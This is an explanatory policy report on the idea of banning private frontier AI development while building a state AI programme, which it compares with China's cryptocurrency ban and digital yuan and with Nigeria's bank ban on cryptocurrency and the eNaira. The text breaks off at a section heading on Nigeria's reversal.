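# Banning private development while building a state version as an AI governance strategy

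## What it would mean to ban private frontier AI and build a state version

One proposed strategy for governing frontier AI is for a government to ban companies from developing it and to develop it itself, alone or with other governments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training them. In the simplest form of the strategy, a legislature outlaws private training of models above a certain size and sets up a public agency to train them instead. The agency can hire the engineers who lost their jobs because of the ban. Proponents usually have in mind systems stronger than today's: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people in nearly every field.

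No government has banned private frontier AI while building its own, though several have done something similar with other technologies. China outlawed private dealing in cryptocurrency while its central bank issued a digital yuan. The United States reserved atomic energy for the state from 1946 to 1954. For most of the twentieth century, nearly everyone in Britain who wanted a telephone had to get it from the Post Office.

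### Two parts, four combinations

The ban and the state programme are separate decisions, and a government can take either one without the other.

MAGIC, a proposal for a single international laboratory, would have that laboratory build advanced AI while everyone else was banned from doing so. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose only a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think the current course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction. They want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to find and stop dangerous AI work, and then use it for a worldwide Halt that might last decades and would apply to state laboratories too.

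A government could also start a state programme without banning private development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Such a programme could run alongside OpenAI and Google, or through contracts with them. The remaining option is to do neither, which Barnett and Scher call Light-Touch. It roughly describes the United States in 2026, where a June executive order set up voluntary government testing and, as the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts, rejected licensing.

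A state AI programme can gradually become a ban on private development. Barnett and Scher also describe a US National Project, which begins as a government effort to build advanced AI first and aims for American control over AI development worldwide. At some point, private laboratories are no longer free to compete with the project, whether or not a law forbids it.

### How companies make frontier AI

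A trained model is a very large set of numbers, which engineers call its weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well and, later, carries out tasks well. This takes computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run on its list in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban on large runs would need a compute threshold. The US government set one for reporting in 2023, when an executive order told companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP; the order lasted until January 2025. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a fixed threshold set at the frontier will soon also cover many models behind it.

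Few organizations can work at this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years.

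According to those estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government that targeted the chips, the easiest part of the business to find, would therefore mostly be dealing with those companies. About half of OpenAI's estimated compute in 2025 went into research and training, and the rest served around a billion users. A ban on training could leave that service running on existing models, but seizing the chips would immediately make the state responsible for it.

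Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. These estimates are mostly accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026.

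American companies hold the lead. In mid-November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a composite test of ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed Astra with 60 and 59. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 46 against 58 for the overall leader, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The gap had been 3 points on the older version of the index, but some of the widening may come from the new version's greater reliance on private test questions.

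China is also behind on hardware, at least at the one site where a direct comparison exists. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Only a ban in Washington would therefore stop the leading developers.

Training produces a file of weights. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes a rack of expensive chips, but seven companies were already selling access to it when Willison wrote. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the leading American companies release some weights but keep their most capable systems behind controlled services. A ban could therefore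 stop the next training run, which needs a site that uses as much electricity as a power station's customers, but it could not recall weights that people have already copied.

### Reasons for and against

Supporters of pairing a ban with a state project usually begin with the race between companies. A company that pauses to test its model loses ground to those that don't, and they all know it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that market competition, like an arms race, could lead developers to loosen restraints, and that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. A single state project would face no such pressure from domestic rivals.

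Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest examination of the claim that a single state project would reduce racing, and it gives the claim only limited support. Teams inside a single project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since firms scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The larger difficulty is international. Pooling all Western compute might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down at the dangerous moment. But China might pool its own compute in response, bureaucracy might cancel out the gain, and a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to stop and test. A ban that holds would end the race at home almost by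 definition, but any claim that it would reduce racing worldwide rests on a guess about how China would respond.

A second argument is that dangerous capabilities should stay in few hands. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, fewer holders means fewer leaks. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a US National Project and high under Light-Touch. They rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of a lasting bad regime as high under the National Project, so on their account a state programme trades one danger for others. These ratings are their own judgement, not measurements. On theft, Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. This supports government help, which several private companies could receive as easily as one public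 agency. Forethought adds that a single project would attract heavier and earlier attacks.

The state programme is meant to preserve the benefits of frontier AI. A ban alone would give up, or at least delay, any medical and scientific advances that better models would bring, and Barnett and Scher list slow benefits among the drawbacks of their own Halt. A public laboratory could continue the work while private development stopped. It is less clear that the public would see much of the result. Companies sell good products cheaply because rivals would otherwise take their customers, and a sole supplier has no such pressure. Forethought suggests letting many firms adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, but notes that a government could withdraw this permission at any time.

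Another argument for a state version is accountability. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and holds that oligarchs should not control it. On this view, voters rather than shareholders should decide what happens to a technology that may take their jobs or endanger their lives. But a state monopoly also removes the outsiders who could check the state. Forethought's main fear is that, with no competing project, fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing and a small group inside government could more easily use the system to seize power permanently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shares the concern about a purely national project and prefers one that several democracies run together under American leadership, since more than one electorate would then have a say. A national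 AI project might well be classified, in which case it would answer to voters only through the few officials cleared to look at it.

Other objections concern the government itself, which may be no more cautious than the companies. The Commission's 2024 recommendation spoke of "racing to" AGI, which is the behaviour the ban is supposed to end. The government may also be bad at the work. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that state ownership and central control damaged competition in communications and computing, a historical claim that can be checked. Another objection is legal. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the public take half the stock of AI firms, Somin (2026) objected in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that this would violate the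 Takings Clause, the part of the US Constitution that limits how government may take private property. A ban takes no stock, so the objection does not apply to it in the same form, but it would apply if the government took the companies' weights and chips for its own laboratory.

Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It compares having one project with having several, and assumes that frontier AI gets built either way. Anyone who thinks that building frontier AI is itself the danger, as Barnett and Scher do, would reject both options.

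### Four kinds of state control

Debate about these proposals often treats four arrangements as one.

Nationalization transfers a company or its assets to state ownership. A government could buy Anthropic, for example, and leave Google free to continue. Under a state monopoly, only the state or a body it authorizes may lawfully carry on an activity. A government could create one without buying anything, by banning private training and starting a new laboratory. A public competitor is a state version that operates alongside private ones, with no ban, so anyone who dislikes it can choose a private one. Soft nationalization leaves ownership unchanged but increases government control through contracts, reporting duties and access rules.

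The last term causes the most confusion. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay, lists thirteen groups of measures that Washington might use, each ordered from mild to severe. For model development, the measures are mandatory reporting of large training runs, prior approval for them, a licence to develop models at all and, most severely, a ban on runs above a threshold. The essay predicts that some mixture of measures from the thirteen groups will be enough for the US government, which would take full ownership only as a last resort, partly because several of the parent companies are each worth more than a trillion dollars. R Street instead uses "soft" to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, in which ownership partly changes hands. The Cairo Review puts less emphasis on ownership than on who holds the model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

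The ban-and-build strategy combines a state monopoly with a working state programme. The government could equip the programme by nationalizing the existing companies, but it would not have to. It could also stop private development without a formal ban. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US president direct private companies' output for national defence. On a literal reading, the government could use it to claim so much of the country's AI compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would lose their business even though their ownership had not changed. Lawyers dispute whether a president could do this in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

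### Five questions for the historical cases

Past attempts to pair a ban with a state version can supply some of the evidence that the arguments about AI lack. Five questions make them comparable:

1. What exactly did the government ban? Forbidding banks to handle a product is a different measure from forbidding people to own it.
2. Did the ban hold, or did the activity continue out of sight?
3. Was the state version any good, and did people use it? Under a monopoly high use proves little, because users have nowhere else to go.
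4. What happened abroad? The banned work may have moved to another country, or a foreign rival may have pulled ahead.
5. How did the arrangement end, if it did, and who ended it?

Money, reactors and telephones are evidence about AI only by analogy. A currency is useful because other people accept it, so a state coin can fail for reasons that would not apply to a state AI model. A reactor needs uranium, which is scarce and hard to hide. AI chips are somewhat scarce and hard to hide too, but anyone can copy the finished weights in an afternoon. A telephone network needs wires in every street, which made a single supplier look natural long before anyone passed a law about it, whereas five companies now train frontier models. Each of those technologies also did a fairly narrow job. A state version of frontier AI would have to serve programmers, scientists, hospitals and soldiers with the same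 product, and most of them already use a private one.

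## China's cryptocurrency ban and the digital yuan

China has restricted cryptocurrency in stages since 2013, and its central bank has developed a digital currency over nearly the same years. Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, recorded on a shared ledger that no central bank runs. The digital yuan, or e-CNY, is a central bank digital currency (CBDC), which is digital money that a central bank issues or authorizes. Cryptocurrency and the digital yuan mostly serve different purposes, and China never banned the digital yuan's main competitors. Both facts weaken the usual reading that Beijing outlawed cryptocurrency to make room for the digital yuan, although the dates are consistent with it.

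### What the rules forbid

In 2013 the People's Bank of China (the central bank) and four other departments classed bitcoin as a virtual commodity that nobody should use as money. Officials recalled this rule in GMT8 Press' *Officials from the People's Bank of China* (2026). In a September 2017 circular, regulators banned initial coin offerings, in which a start-up sells newly created tokens to the public, and barred trading platforms from exchanging cryptocurrency for yuan. China's large exchanges closed or moved abroad. Mik notes in *Crypto landscapes in China and Hong Kong* (2026) that the circular implicitly left people free to own tokens, and some courts continued to enforce contracts to deliver them.

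Most of the remaining legal cryptocurrency business ended in 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, banned mining, the computing work that keeps bitcoin's ledger and creates new coins. In September the central bank and nine other bodies, including the Supreme People's Court, issued Notice No. 237. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it prohibited any use of cryptocurrency as money, any service that exchanged it for yuan or other tokens, and any business that dealt in derivatives, provided price information or matched buyers with sellers. Banks could not open accounts or clear payments for such businesses, internet companies could not host or advertise them, and no company could put the word "cryptocurrency" in its name. Foreign exchanges could no longer serve Chinese residents online. Mik explains that Beijing had little direct power over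 those exchanges, so it enforced the rule through their employees and suppliers inside China.

The lawyers Yang, Ge and colleagues observe that the 2021 notice, No. 237, did not mention tokenized assets, such as claims on a building's rent that a company turns into tradable tokens. It also did not clearly cover tokens that Chinese firms issued through companies abroad. On 6 February 2026 eight authorities addressed both in Notice No. 42, which replaced No. 237. According to Conventus Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the new notice, and it took effect immediately.

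Much of No. 42 repeats the older text. The main additions concern stablecoins, privately issued tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. Nobody, in China or abroad, may now issue one tied to the yuan without official approval. Chinese firms and the foreign companies they control also need approval to issue any cryptocurrency abroad. Tokenizing assets inside China is illegal except with permission and on infrastructure that the state designates. Companies that want to sell tokens abroad backed by Chinese assets must first clear the sale with regulators.

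Lawyers disagree about how much the filing procedure allows. Charltons' *China's Regulatory Position on Virtual Currencies and RWA* (2026) describes it as the first lawful route for Chinese companies to issue tokenized assets overseas. Liao, Xia and colleagues, writing for the law firm Han Kun about cryptocurrencies rather than tokenized assets, think an ordinary commercial project is very unlikely to win approval. Mik reports speculation that the exception exists so that a yuan stablecoin can one day be issued in Hong Kong. If so, the state would be reserving yuan stablecoins for itself or for firms it picks.

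### Owning cryptocurrency is not a crime

China does not appear to have banned private individuals from owning cryptocurrency in June 2025, although many websites report that it did. On 28 November 2025 the central bank met the police ministry, the top court and ten other bodies to discuss a revival of trading. Its published account, the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*, cites only the 2021 notice as the rule in force. A ban on ownership introduced five months earlier would have been an obvious rule to cite. Liao and colleagues compare the 2021 and 2026 notices in detail and mention no rule issued between them and no ban on holding tokens.

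Mik states that possessing cryptocurrency is not a criminal offence, and reads the 2026 notice as not criminalising individual trading either, unless it disrupts financial order. Mik also writes that authorities consider holding stablecoins illegal, but cites no provision that punishes holders. The nearest criminal offence is illegally raising money from the public, and one of its thresholds is that more than 150 people are affected.

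Ownership comes with very little legal protection. Under both notices, a contract to invest in cryptocurrency is void if it violates "public order and good morals", and the parties bear their own losses. Even before 2021, a trader who lost about 123,000 dollar-pegged stablecoins on the Huobi exchange sued and got nothing, because the courts held that the loss did not arise from lawful transactions. Yet when prosecutors charged a gang that tricked European men into buying a fake coin, the court treated the stolen tokens as property, because otherwise there could have been no theft.

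China banned cryptocurrency businesses but left the legal status of cryptocurrency itself unclear. A comparable AI rule would forbid companies from training, hosting or selling models, while still letting people keep copies on their own computers.

### The fall and return of mining

Mining is the part of the cryptocurrency business that most resembles AI training, because it needs specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Miners run machines that guess at the solution to a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger and collects new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, and a country's share of mining is its share of the global hashrate.

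University of Cambridge researchers put China's share of bitcoin mining at 65% in 2020, with the Xinjiang region alone at about 36%, Asia Times reported. The share was already shrinking before the ban, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021). Between September 2019 and April 2021, the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. After the ban, China's measured share fell to zero. Later figures from Cambridge Judge Business School show that it had recovered to 21.11% by January 2022, second to the United States at 37.84%.

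Neither the zero nor the 21% is very reliable, because there is no public register of miners. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the income, and a pool can estimate each machine's location from its internet address. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collects these locations from a few cooperating pools and treats them as typical of the whole world. It says the sample has covered only 32% to 38% of global hashrate, and the set of pools has changed over time. One of them, ViaBTC, dropped out for the last two months of the data.

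A miner can also hide by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a machine in Sichuan appear to be in another country. This probably explains part of the sudden recovery. Many miners probably kept running through the summer of 2021 using foreign IP addresses, since they could hardly have removed nearly every machine in China and then rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity within months. The ban did drive a large amount of mining abroad, but nobody knows how far Chinese mining fell at its lowest point.

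More recently, the mining company Luxor's Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14% in October 2025. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) gives the figure as 14.05%, up from 13.8% a quarter earlier, which made China third after the United States and Russia. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%, according to Particle.news' *China Quietly Reclaims No. 3 Spot in Bitcoin Mining*. Although China's share fell from 21% in 2022 to 14% in 2025, the computing power it represents grew greatly because the worldwide total increased several times over.

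Equipment sales provide a way to check for mining in China without relying on internet addresses. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Some buyers may have shipped their machines abroad, but such a large rise would be unlikely if the ban were working.

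LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* describes individuals and companies mining again to take advantage of low-cost electricity and a boom in data centre construction in energy-rich provinces. Their success is limited evidence about AI. Each mining machine works alone, so an operator can scatter a thousand of them across sheds and spare server rooms, but the chips in a frontier training run have to exchange data constantly, which so far has favoured a few enormous sites. The mining case does show that local supervision can fail for years, even in a country with a strong police force and state-owned power grids, if the work is profitable and operators can divide it up.

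### Trading through private wallets

Trading fell sharply and then revived in a different form. Chainalysis, a company that analyses public ledgers, estimated that people in China received $256 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2021 (Forkast, 2021) and $86.4 billion, about a third as much, in the year to June 2023 (FXStreet, 2023). The 2022 price crash would have lowered the total anyway, but a worldwide crash alone would not have cut East Asia's share of world activity from around 30% in 2019 to under 10% by mid-2022.

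The revival relies mainly on dollar stablecoins. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports figures from Chainalysis. In the year to June 2026, wallets that the company attributes to mainland China moved $104.1 billion in stablecoins in 18.1 million transfers. The owners controlled these wallets themselves, without going through a bank or exchange. The number of wallets sending stablecoins directly to other users had grown 43-fold in a little over two years.

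These wallets held only about $3.1 billion on average, so each dollar changed hands more than thirty times in the year. People were evidently using the tokens more to pay for things or move money than to save. The average transfer was about $5,750, which is large for a retail purchase but small for an import payment. Chainalysis has to infer which wallets are Chinese because the ledger shows addresses, not nationalities. The $104.1 billion is also not directly comparable with the earlier totals, which counted all cryptocurrency received. Still, the central bank acknowledged in November 2025 that speculation had "resurged".

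A buyer on the mainland typically finds a dealer privately, pays in yuan by ordinary bank transfer and waits for the tokens. If the dealer keeps the money, Mik notes, the buyer has no legal recourse. The ban also removed the firms that would have checked customers' identities and the source of their money. Foreign companies paid in stablecoins by Chinese partners must now do those checks themselves, according to International Business Times.

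### Hong Kong as the licensed outlet

Hong Kong belongs to China but has its own currency, courts and financial regulators, and it licenses much of the cryptocurrency activity that the mainland bans. In 2023 a Hong Kong court ruled that cryptocurrency is property, in a case that followed the collapse of the exchange Gatecoin. The Securities and Futures Commission licenses trading platforms, and a law on stablecoins took effect in August 2025. Chainalysis estimated that Hong Kong received $64 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2023, three quarters of the mainland's total, with 0.5% of the mainland's population. International Business Times reported that licensed firms had brought a net $17.4 billion into the city by mid-2026.

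Liao and colleagues call Hong Kong a kind of regulatory testing ground. It lets China take part in an industry it keeps out of the mainland, and learn from the results. Mainland residents gain no lawful access, because firms in Hong Kong may not market to them or serve them. Beijing also restricts what Chinese companies can do there. When the technology groups Ant and JD.com planned stablecoins under Hong Kong's new law, China's central bank reportedly objected to private companies issuing any form of currency, and the plans stopped. Since February 2026, Chinese-controlled companies have needed mainland approval to issue tokens in Hong Kong.

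### How the digital yuan works

The People's Bank of China began research on a digital currency in 2014 and started trials in late 2019. Under its two-tier design, the central bank issues digital yuan to authorized banks, which open wallets for the public, check identities and handle payments. At the end of 2025 there were ten such operators. They included the big state banks as well as WeBank and MYbank, the online banks of Tencent and Ant, according to Caixin's *Digital Yuan Overhaul Targets Mass Adoption, Cross-Border Use* (2026). The roster reportedly grew to 30 in August 2026, and *PBOC Widens Digital Yuan Roster to 30 in Push Under Five-Year Plan* describes every newcomer as a commercial lender.

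Digital yuan wallets come in four grades. The simplest requires only a phone number and has low limits on balances and payments. The highest requires a customer to show identity papers in person and link a bank account, and in principle has no payment limit. Payments between simple wallets are fairly private, though unlike cash, they leave a trail. Payments through Alipay and WeChat Pay, the two dominant payment apps, leave one too. But according to Mik, the apps, unlike the digital yuan, provide no easy way to freeze a customer's money or control how the customer spends it.

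Until the end of 2025, the digital yuan was legally a kind of cash. A balance was a direct claim on the central bank, like a banknote, and paid no interest. People therefore had little reason to keep money in a digital yuan wallet unless the government was handing out subsidies or vouchers through it. Banks also had little reason to promote the digital yuan, because they could not lend the money out.

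On 1 January 2026 the central bank made money in a digital yuan wallet a deposit at the commercial bank that provides the wallet (Xinhua Silk Road, 2026). Verified wallets earn interest at about the rate of an ordinary current account, deposit insurance covers up to 500,000 yuan per customer at each bank, and the bank can use the money in its own business. Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, describes the change in China Daily's *Advancing from digital cash to digital deposit money* (2026) as the move to a second version of the currency. The central bank still runs the core system and sets the rules, but a user's balance is now hard to tell apart from money in any other bank account.

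The digital yuan's most distinctive feature is probably programmable payment. A payer can set conditions in a small program called a smart contract, and the system releases the money only when the recipient meets them. Caixin gives the example of the liquor maker Luzhou Laojiao, which arranged loans for its distributors with Agricultural Bank of China in 2023. The smart contract limited the money to specified payments and let the lender track it throughout.

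### Who uses it

By the end of 2025 people and organizations had made about 3.57 billion payments in digital yuan, worth 19.5 trillion yuan, according to Caixin. They had opened 230 million personal wallets and 19 million corporate ones. Dividing value by number gives an average payment of about 5,500 yuan, or roughly $780. That is far more than a bus fare or a restaurant bill, and the average has kept rising. Official totals from different dates, which FXStreet (2023), Caixin's *China to Allow Interest on Digital Yuan in Major Overhaul* (2025) and Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026) also report, give these averages:

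| Period | Payments | Value in yuan | Average payment in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to June 2023 | 950 million | 1.8 trillion | 1,900 |
| Launch to November 2025 | 3.48 billion | 16.7 trillion | 4,800 |
| Launch to December 2025 | 3.57 billion | 19.5 trillion | 5,500 |
| Launch to September 2026 | 4.3 billion | 31 trillion | 7,200 |
| September 2026 alone | 99.67 million | 1.87 trillion | 18,800 |

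The totals rose oddly fast between November and December, when users made some 90 million payments worth about 2.8 trillion yuan, or around 31,000 yuan each. The month accounted for a seventh of all the value since launch. Such a jump could come from companies or public bodies settling year-end accounts, but not from shoppers. A few enormous payments can raise the average, so the typical user may still be making small purchases, but most of the money must belong to businesses and government. This fits Mik's impression that use is currently restricted to some government agencies and state companies.

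The number of wallets overstates how much people use the digital yuan. Even if personal wallets had made every payment up to the end of 2025, they would have averaged only about 16 payments each in six years. In September 2026 there were fewer than half as many payments as personal wallets. People also kept very little money in them, at least in the early years. In mid-2023 the whole country held 16.5 billion digital yuan, which FXStreet gives as 0.16% of the money supply. That percentage is correct only if the money supply means notes and coins, and the share would be much smaller if bank deposits were included.

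Alipay and WeChat Pay handle far more money than the digital yuan. Ant Group's 2020 share prospectus put Alipay's payments in mainland China at 118 trillion yuan in the year to June 2020. At that rate, Alipay would take about two months to match everything the digital yuan handled up to the end of 2025. Crypto Valley Journal compares the digital yuan with UnionPay, the national bank-card network, which handles 279 trillion yuan a year. The digital yuan's running total in November 2025 was about 6% of that. The value of digital yuan payments was 123% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, but the number of payments grew only 12%, so use is growing in large transfers and hardly at all in everyday shopping.

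### Whether the ban cleared a market

If China had wanted to protect the digital yuan from competition, it would have had more reason to ban Alipay and WeChat Pay than cryptocurrency. Almost nobody in China used bitcoin for everyday purchases, even when trading it was legal, while hundreds of millions of people already paid with their phones. The government left both apps in business, and their affiliated banks help distribute the digital yuan. Pekingnology's *Yi Gang on China's Digital Yuan* summarizes a talk in which Yi Gang, who was governor of the central bank until 2023, presented the currency as neither contradicting nor replacing the apps. Trivium China's *PBoC reclassifies e-CNY as interest-bearing deposit in major overhaul* (2026) adds that the currency's old status as digital cash had largely confined it to retail payments, where the apps were strongest.

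In retail payments, the digital yuan competed with legal private apps and did poorly. It had official backing, subsidies and 230 million wallets, but it offered shoppers little that their existing apps did not. This is evidence of how state products fare against private competition, more than of how state monopolies perform. China treats private AI companies similarly to payment apps, controlling them closely without banning them.

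Cross-border payment is the one area where banned cryptocurrencies and the digital yuan compete. Exporters can settle invoices in dollar stablecoins, but the central bank would like them to use digital yuan. It promotes this mainly through mBridge, a settlement network it runs with the monetary authorities of Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. From its launch in 2021 to November 2025, mBridge carried 4,047 payments worth 387.2 billion yuan (about $55 billion), with about 95% of the value in digital yuan. By comparison, Chainalysis attributes $104.1 billion in stablecoin transfers to mainland wallets in a single year. The comparison is loose because many of those transfers were probably domestic. Still, after five years of prohibition, stablecoins remain at least competitive with the digital yuan in the market where the ban should have helped it most.

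### What the government wanted and what it got

Officials have seldom justified the ban as a way to help the digital yuan. In 2021 they cited financial stability and, for mining, energy savings. In November 2025 the central bank said that stablecoins could not meet customer identification requirements and so carried risks of money laundering, fundraising fraud and illegal transfers abroad. When Notice No. 42 came out, regulators added that stablecoins can serve some of the functions of official money and so affect monetary sovereignty, the state's control over its own currency. The Ministry of State Security has since warned that criminals demand ransoms in cryptocurrency and that foreign intelligence agencies could pay spies with it, as Global Times' *Virtual currencies not a legal 'safe haven' for criminal activities* (2026) reports.

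The ban probably protected financial stability. China has no licensed exchange that could collapse and no banks that lend against bitcoin, so when prices crashed in 2022, the losses fell on individuals who had gone around the rules. Mik thinks regulators mainly want to stop cryptocurrency from circulating at home, more than to punish individuals. By that standard the ban seems to have succeeded, since stablecoin balances averaged $3.1 billion in a country of 1.4 billion people. Mik also cites a count of court cases that shows civil disputes over cryptocurrency falling by 18% after 2021 and criminal cases by 26.6%. The drop in civil cases is weak evidence, since people have less reason to sue once judges treat their contracts as void.

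The results on crime and capital controls are worse. China limits how much money its residents may send abroad, and stablecoins let them get around the limit without a bank's supervision. A licensed exchange would have kept customer records that investigators could demand. Without one, police have to trace wallets on a public ledger and work out who owns them. The mining figures suggest that the energy saving was partly temporary.

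The government has responded with more enforcement. In October 2026 a resolution by the Communist Party's Central Committee called for tougher action against officials who take bribes in cryptocurrency, but it contained no new trading ban, according to *China calls for tougher crackdown on crypto bribes, corruption* (2026). The following month, five years after China outlawed cryptocurrency mining, a State Council report on financial work still covered efforts to curb it, according to EconoTimes' *China's State Council Details Oversight of Tokenization, Virtual Currencies*.

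## Nigeria's bank ban on cryptocurrency and the eNaira

Nigeria restricted cryptocurrency much more narrowly than China did. In February 2021 its central bank told banks to stop serving people and companies that traded it, and in October the central bank launched its own digital currency, the eNaira. The bank ban lasted until December 2023, and trading continued throughout. The eNaira is still running, but hardly anyone pays with it.

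### An order to banks

The Central Bank of Nigeria's letter of 5 February 2021 ordered banks and other financial institutions to identify the accounts of anyone who traded cryptocurrency or ran an exchange, and to close them immediately, according to the law firm Templars' guide *The CBN Letter on Cryptocurrency* (2021). Banks that disobeyed risked a fine or, in an extreme case, the loss of their licence, while customers who traded risked only the closure of their accounts.

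Some news outlets reported a ban on trading, including Deutsche Welle in *Nigeria's crypto crackdown causes confusion* (Muvunyi, 2021). The central bank was partly to blame, because its press release of 7 February called the use of cryptocurrency "a direct contravention of existing law". In March a deputy governor, Adamu Lamtek, said the bank had prohibited only dealings in cryptocurrency through banks and had not restricted its use, according to CoinDesk's *Nigeria's Central Bank*. The order made it harder to pay for coins, but it did not make owning or selling them a crime. The closest AI equivalent would be ordering cloud companies to stop renting chips to AI developers while leaving training itself legal.

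The central bank also said that the letter contained nothing new, because a January 2017 circular had already forbidden banks to deal in cryptocurrency. Templars reports that the market had understood the circular to cover only the banks' own dealings, not customers' payments to exchanges.

Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, had announced in September 2020 that it would generally treat cryptocurrencies as securities and that firms offering services in them should register. In May 2022 it issued rules requiring exchanges to have at least 500 million naira in capital, about $1.2 million, as Smith (2022) reported for S&P Global. A company could therefore meet the commission's requirements while banks were still barred from taking its money.

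The central bank's stated reasons were crime, the risk of losses for young investors, and its position as the issuer of Nigeria's legal tender. Templars concluded that the letter was at least partly meant to protect the naira. None of these reasons refers to a digital currency, which the bank had been studying since 2017.

### Trading between individuals

After the order, much of the trade moved to peer-to-peer platforms, where people trade directly with each other. On a platform such as Paxful or LocalBitcoins, the seller deposits coins with the platform, the buyer sends naira to the seller's bank account, and the platform releases the coins once the seller confirms the payment. The bank sees one person paying another and cannot easily tell a bitcoin purchase from a loan between friends.

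Nigerians reportedly traded more than $400 million in cryptocurrency on local platforms in 2020. In the first half of 2021 they traded $204 million in bitcoin peer-to-peer, more than the rest of Africa combined, according to CoinDesk's *Nigeria Is the Lion of Africa in Bitcoin P2P Trading* (2021). Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Peer-To-Peer Trading In Nigeria Rises 27% Since Central Bank’s Ban* took its 27% figure from the same data provider, UsefulTulips. A year after the ban, Adesina's *Nigeria’s Bitcoin P2P trading surge by 16% since CBN enforced crypto ban* (2022) reported an annual rise of 16% and a volume of $400 million on Paxful and LocalBitcoins, compared with $160 million in Kenya.

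These figures rule out a collapse, but they are weaker evidence of a boom than the headlines suggest. The platform counts cover only bitcoin and exclude private deals. They are also in dollars, and a bitcoin cost several times as much in 2021 as in 2020, so a 16% rise in value probably means fewer coins changed hands. There is no matching count for the exchanges that lost their bank accounts, so it is unclear how much of the peer-to-peer trade was new and how much had moved from those exchanges.

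Other evidence points to a move away from the banks. Nearly two-thirds of 360 Nigerian cryptocurrency investors in a 2022 survey by the exchange KuCoin had bought coins peer-to-peer with ordinary money. Adedeji Owonibi, who runs a blockchain consultancy, told Smith that banks had lost the fees on these transactions, although Access Bank, the country's largest lender, said its revenue had not suffered. The order caused some inconvenience. Jimi Ogbobine of Agusto Consulting thought Nigerians abroad were reluctant to send cryptocurrency home because their families could not walk into a bank and exchange it for naira.

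### The reversal and the growth of stablecoins

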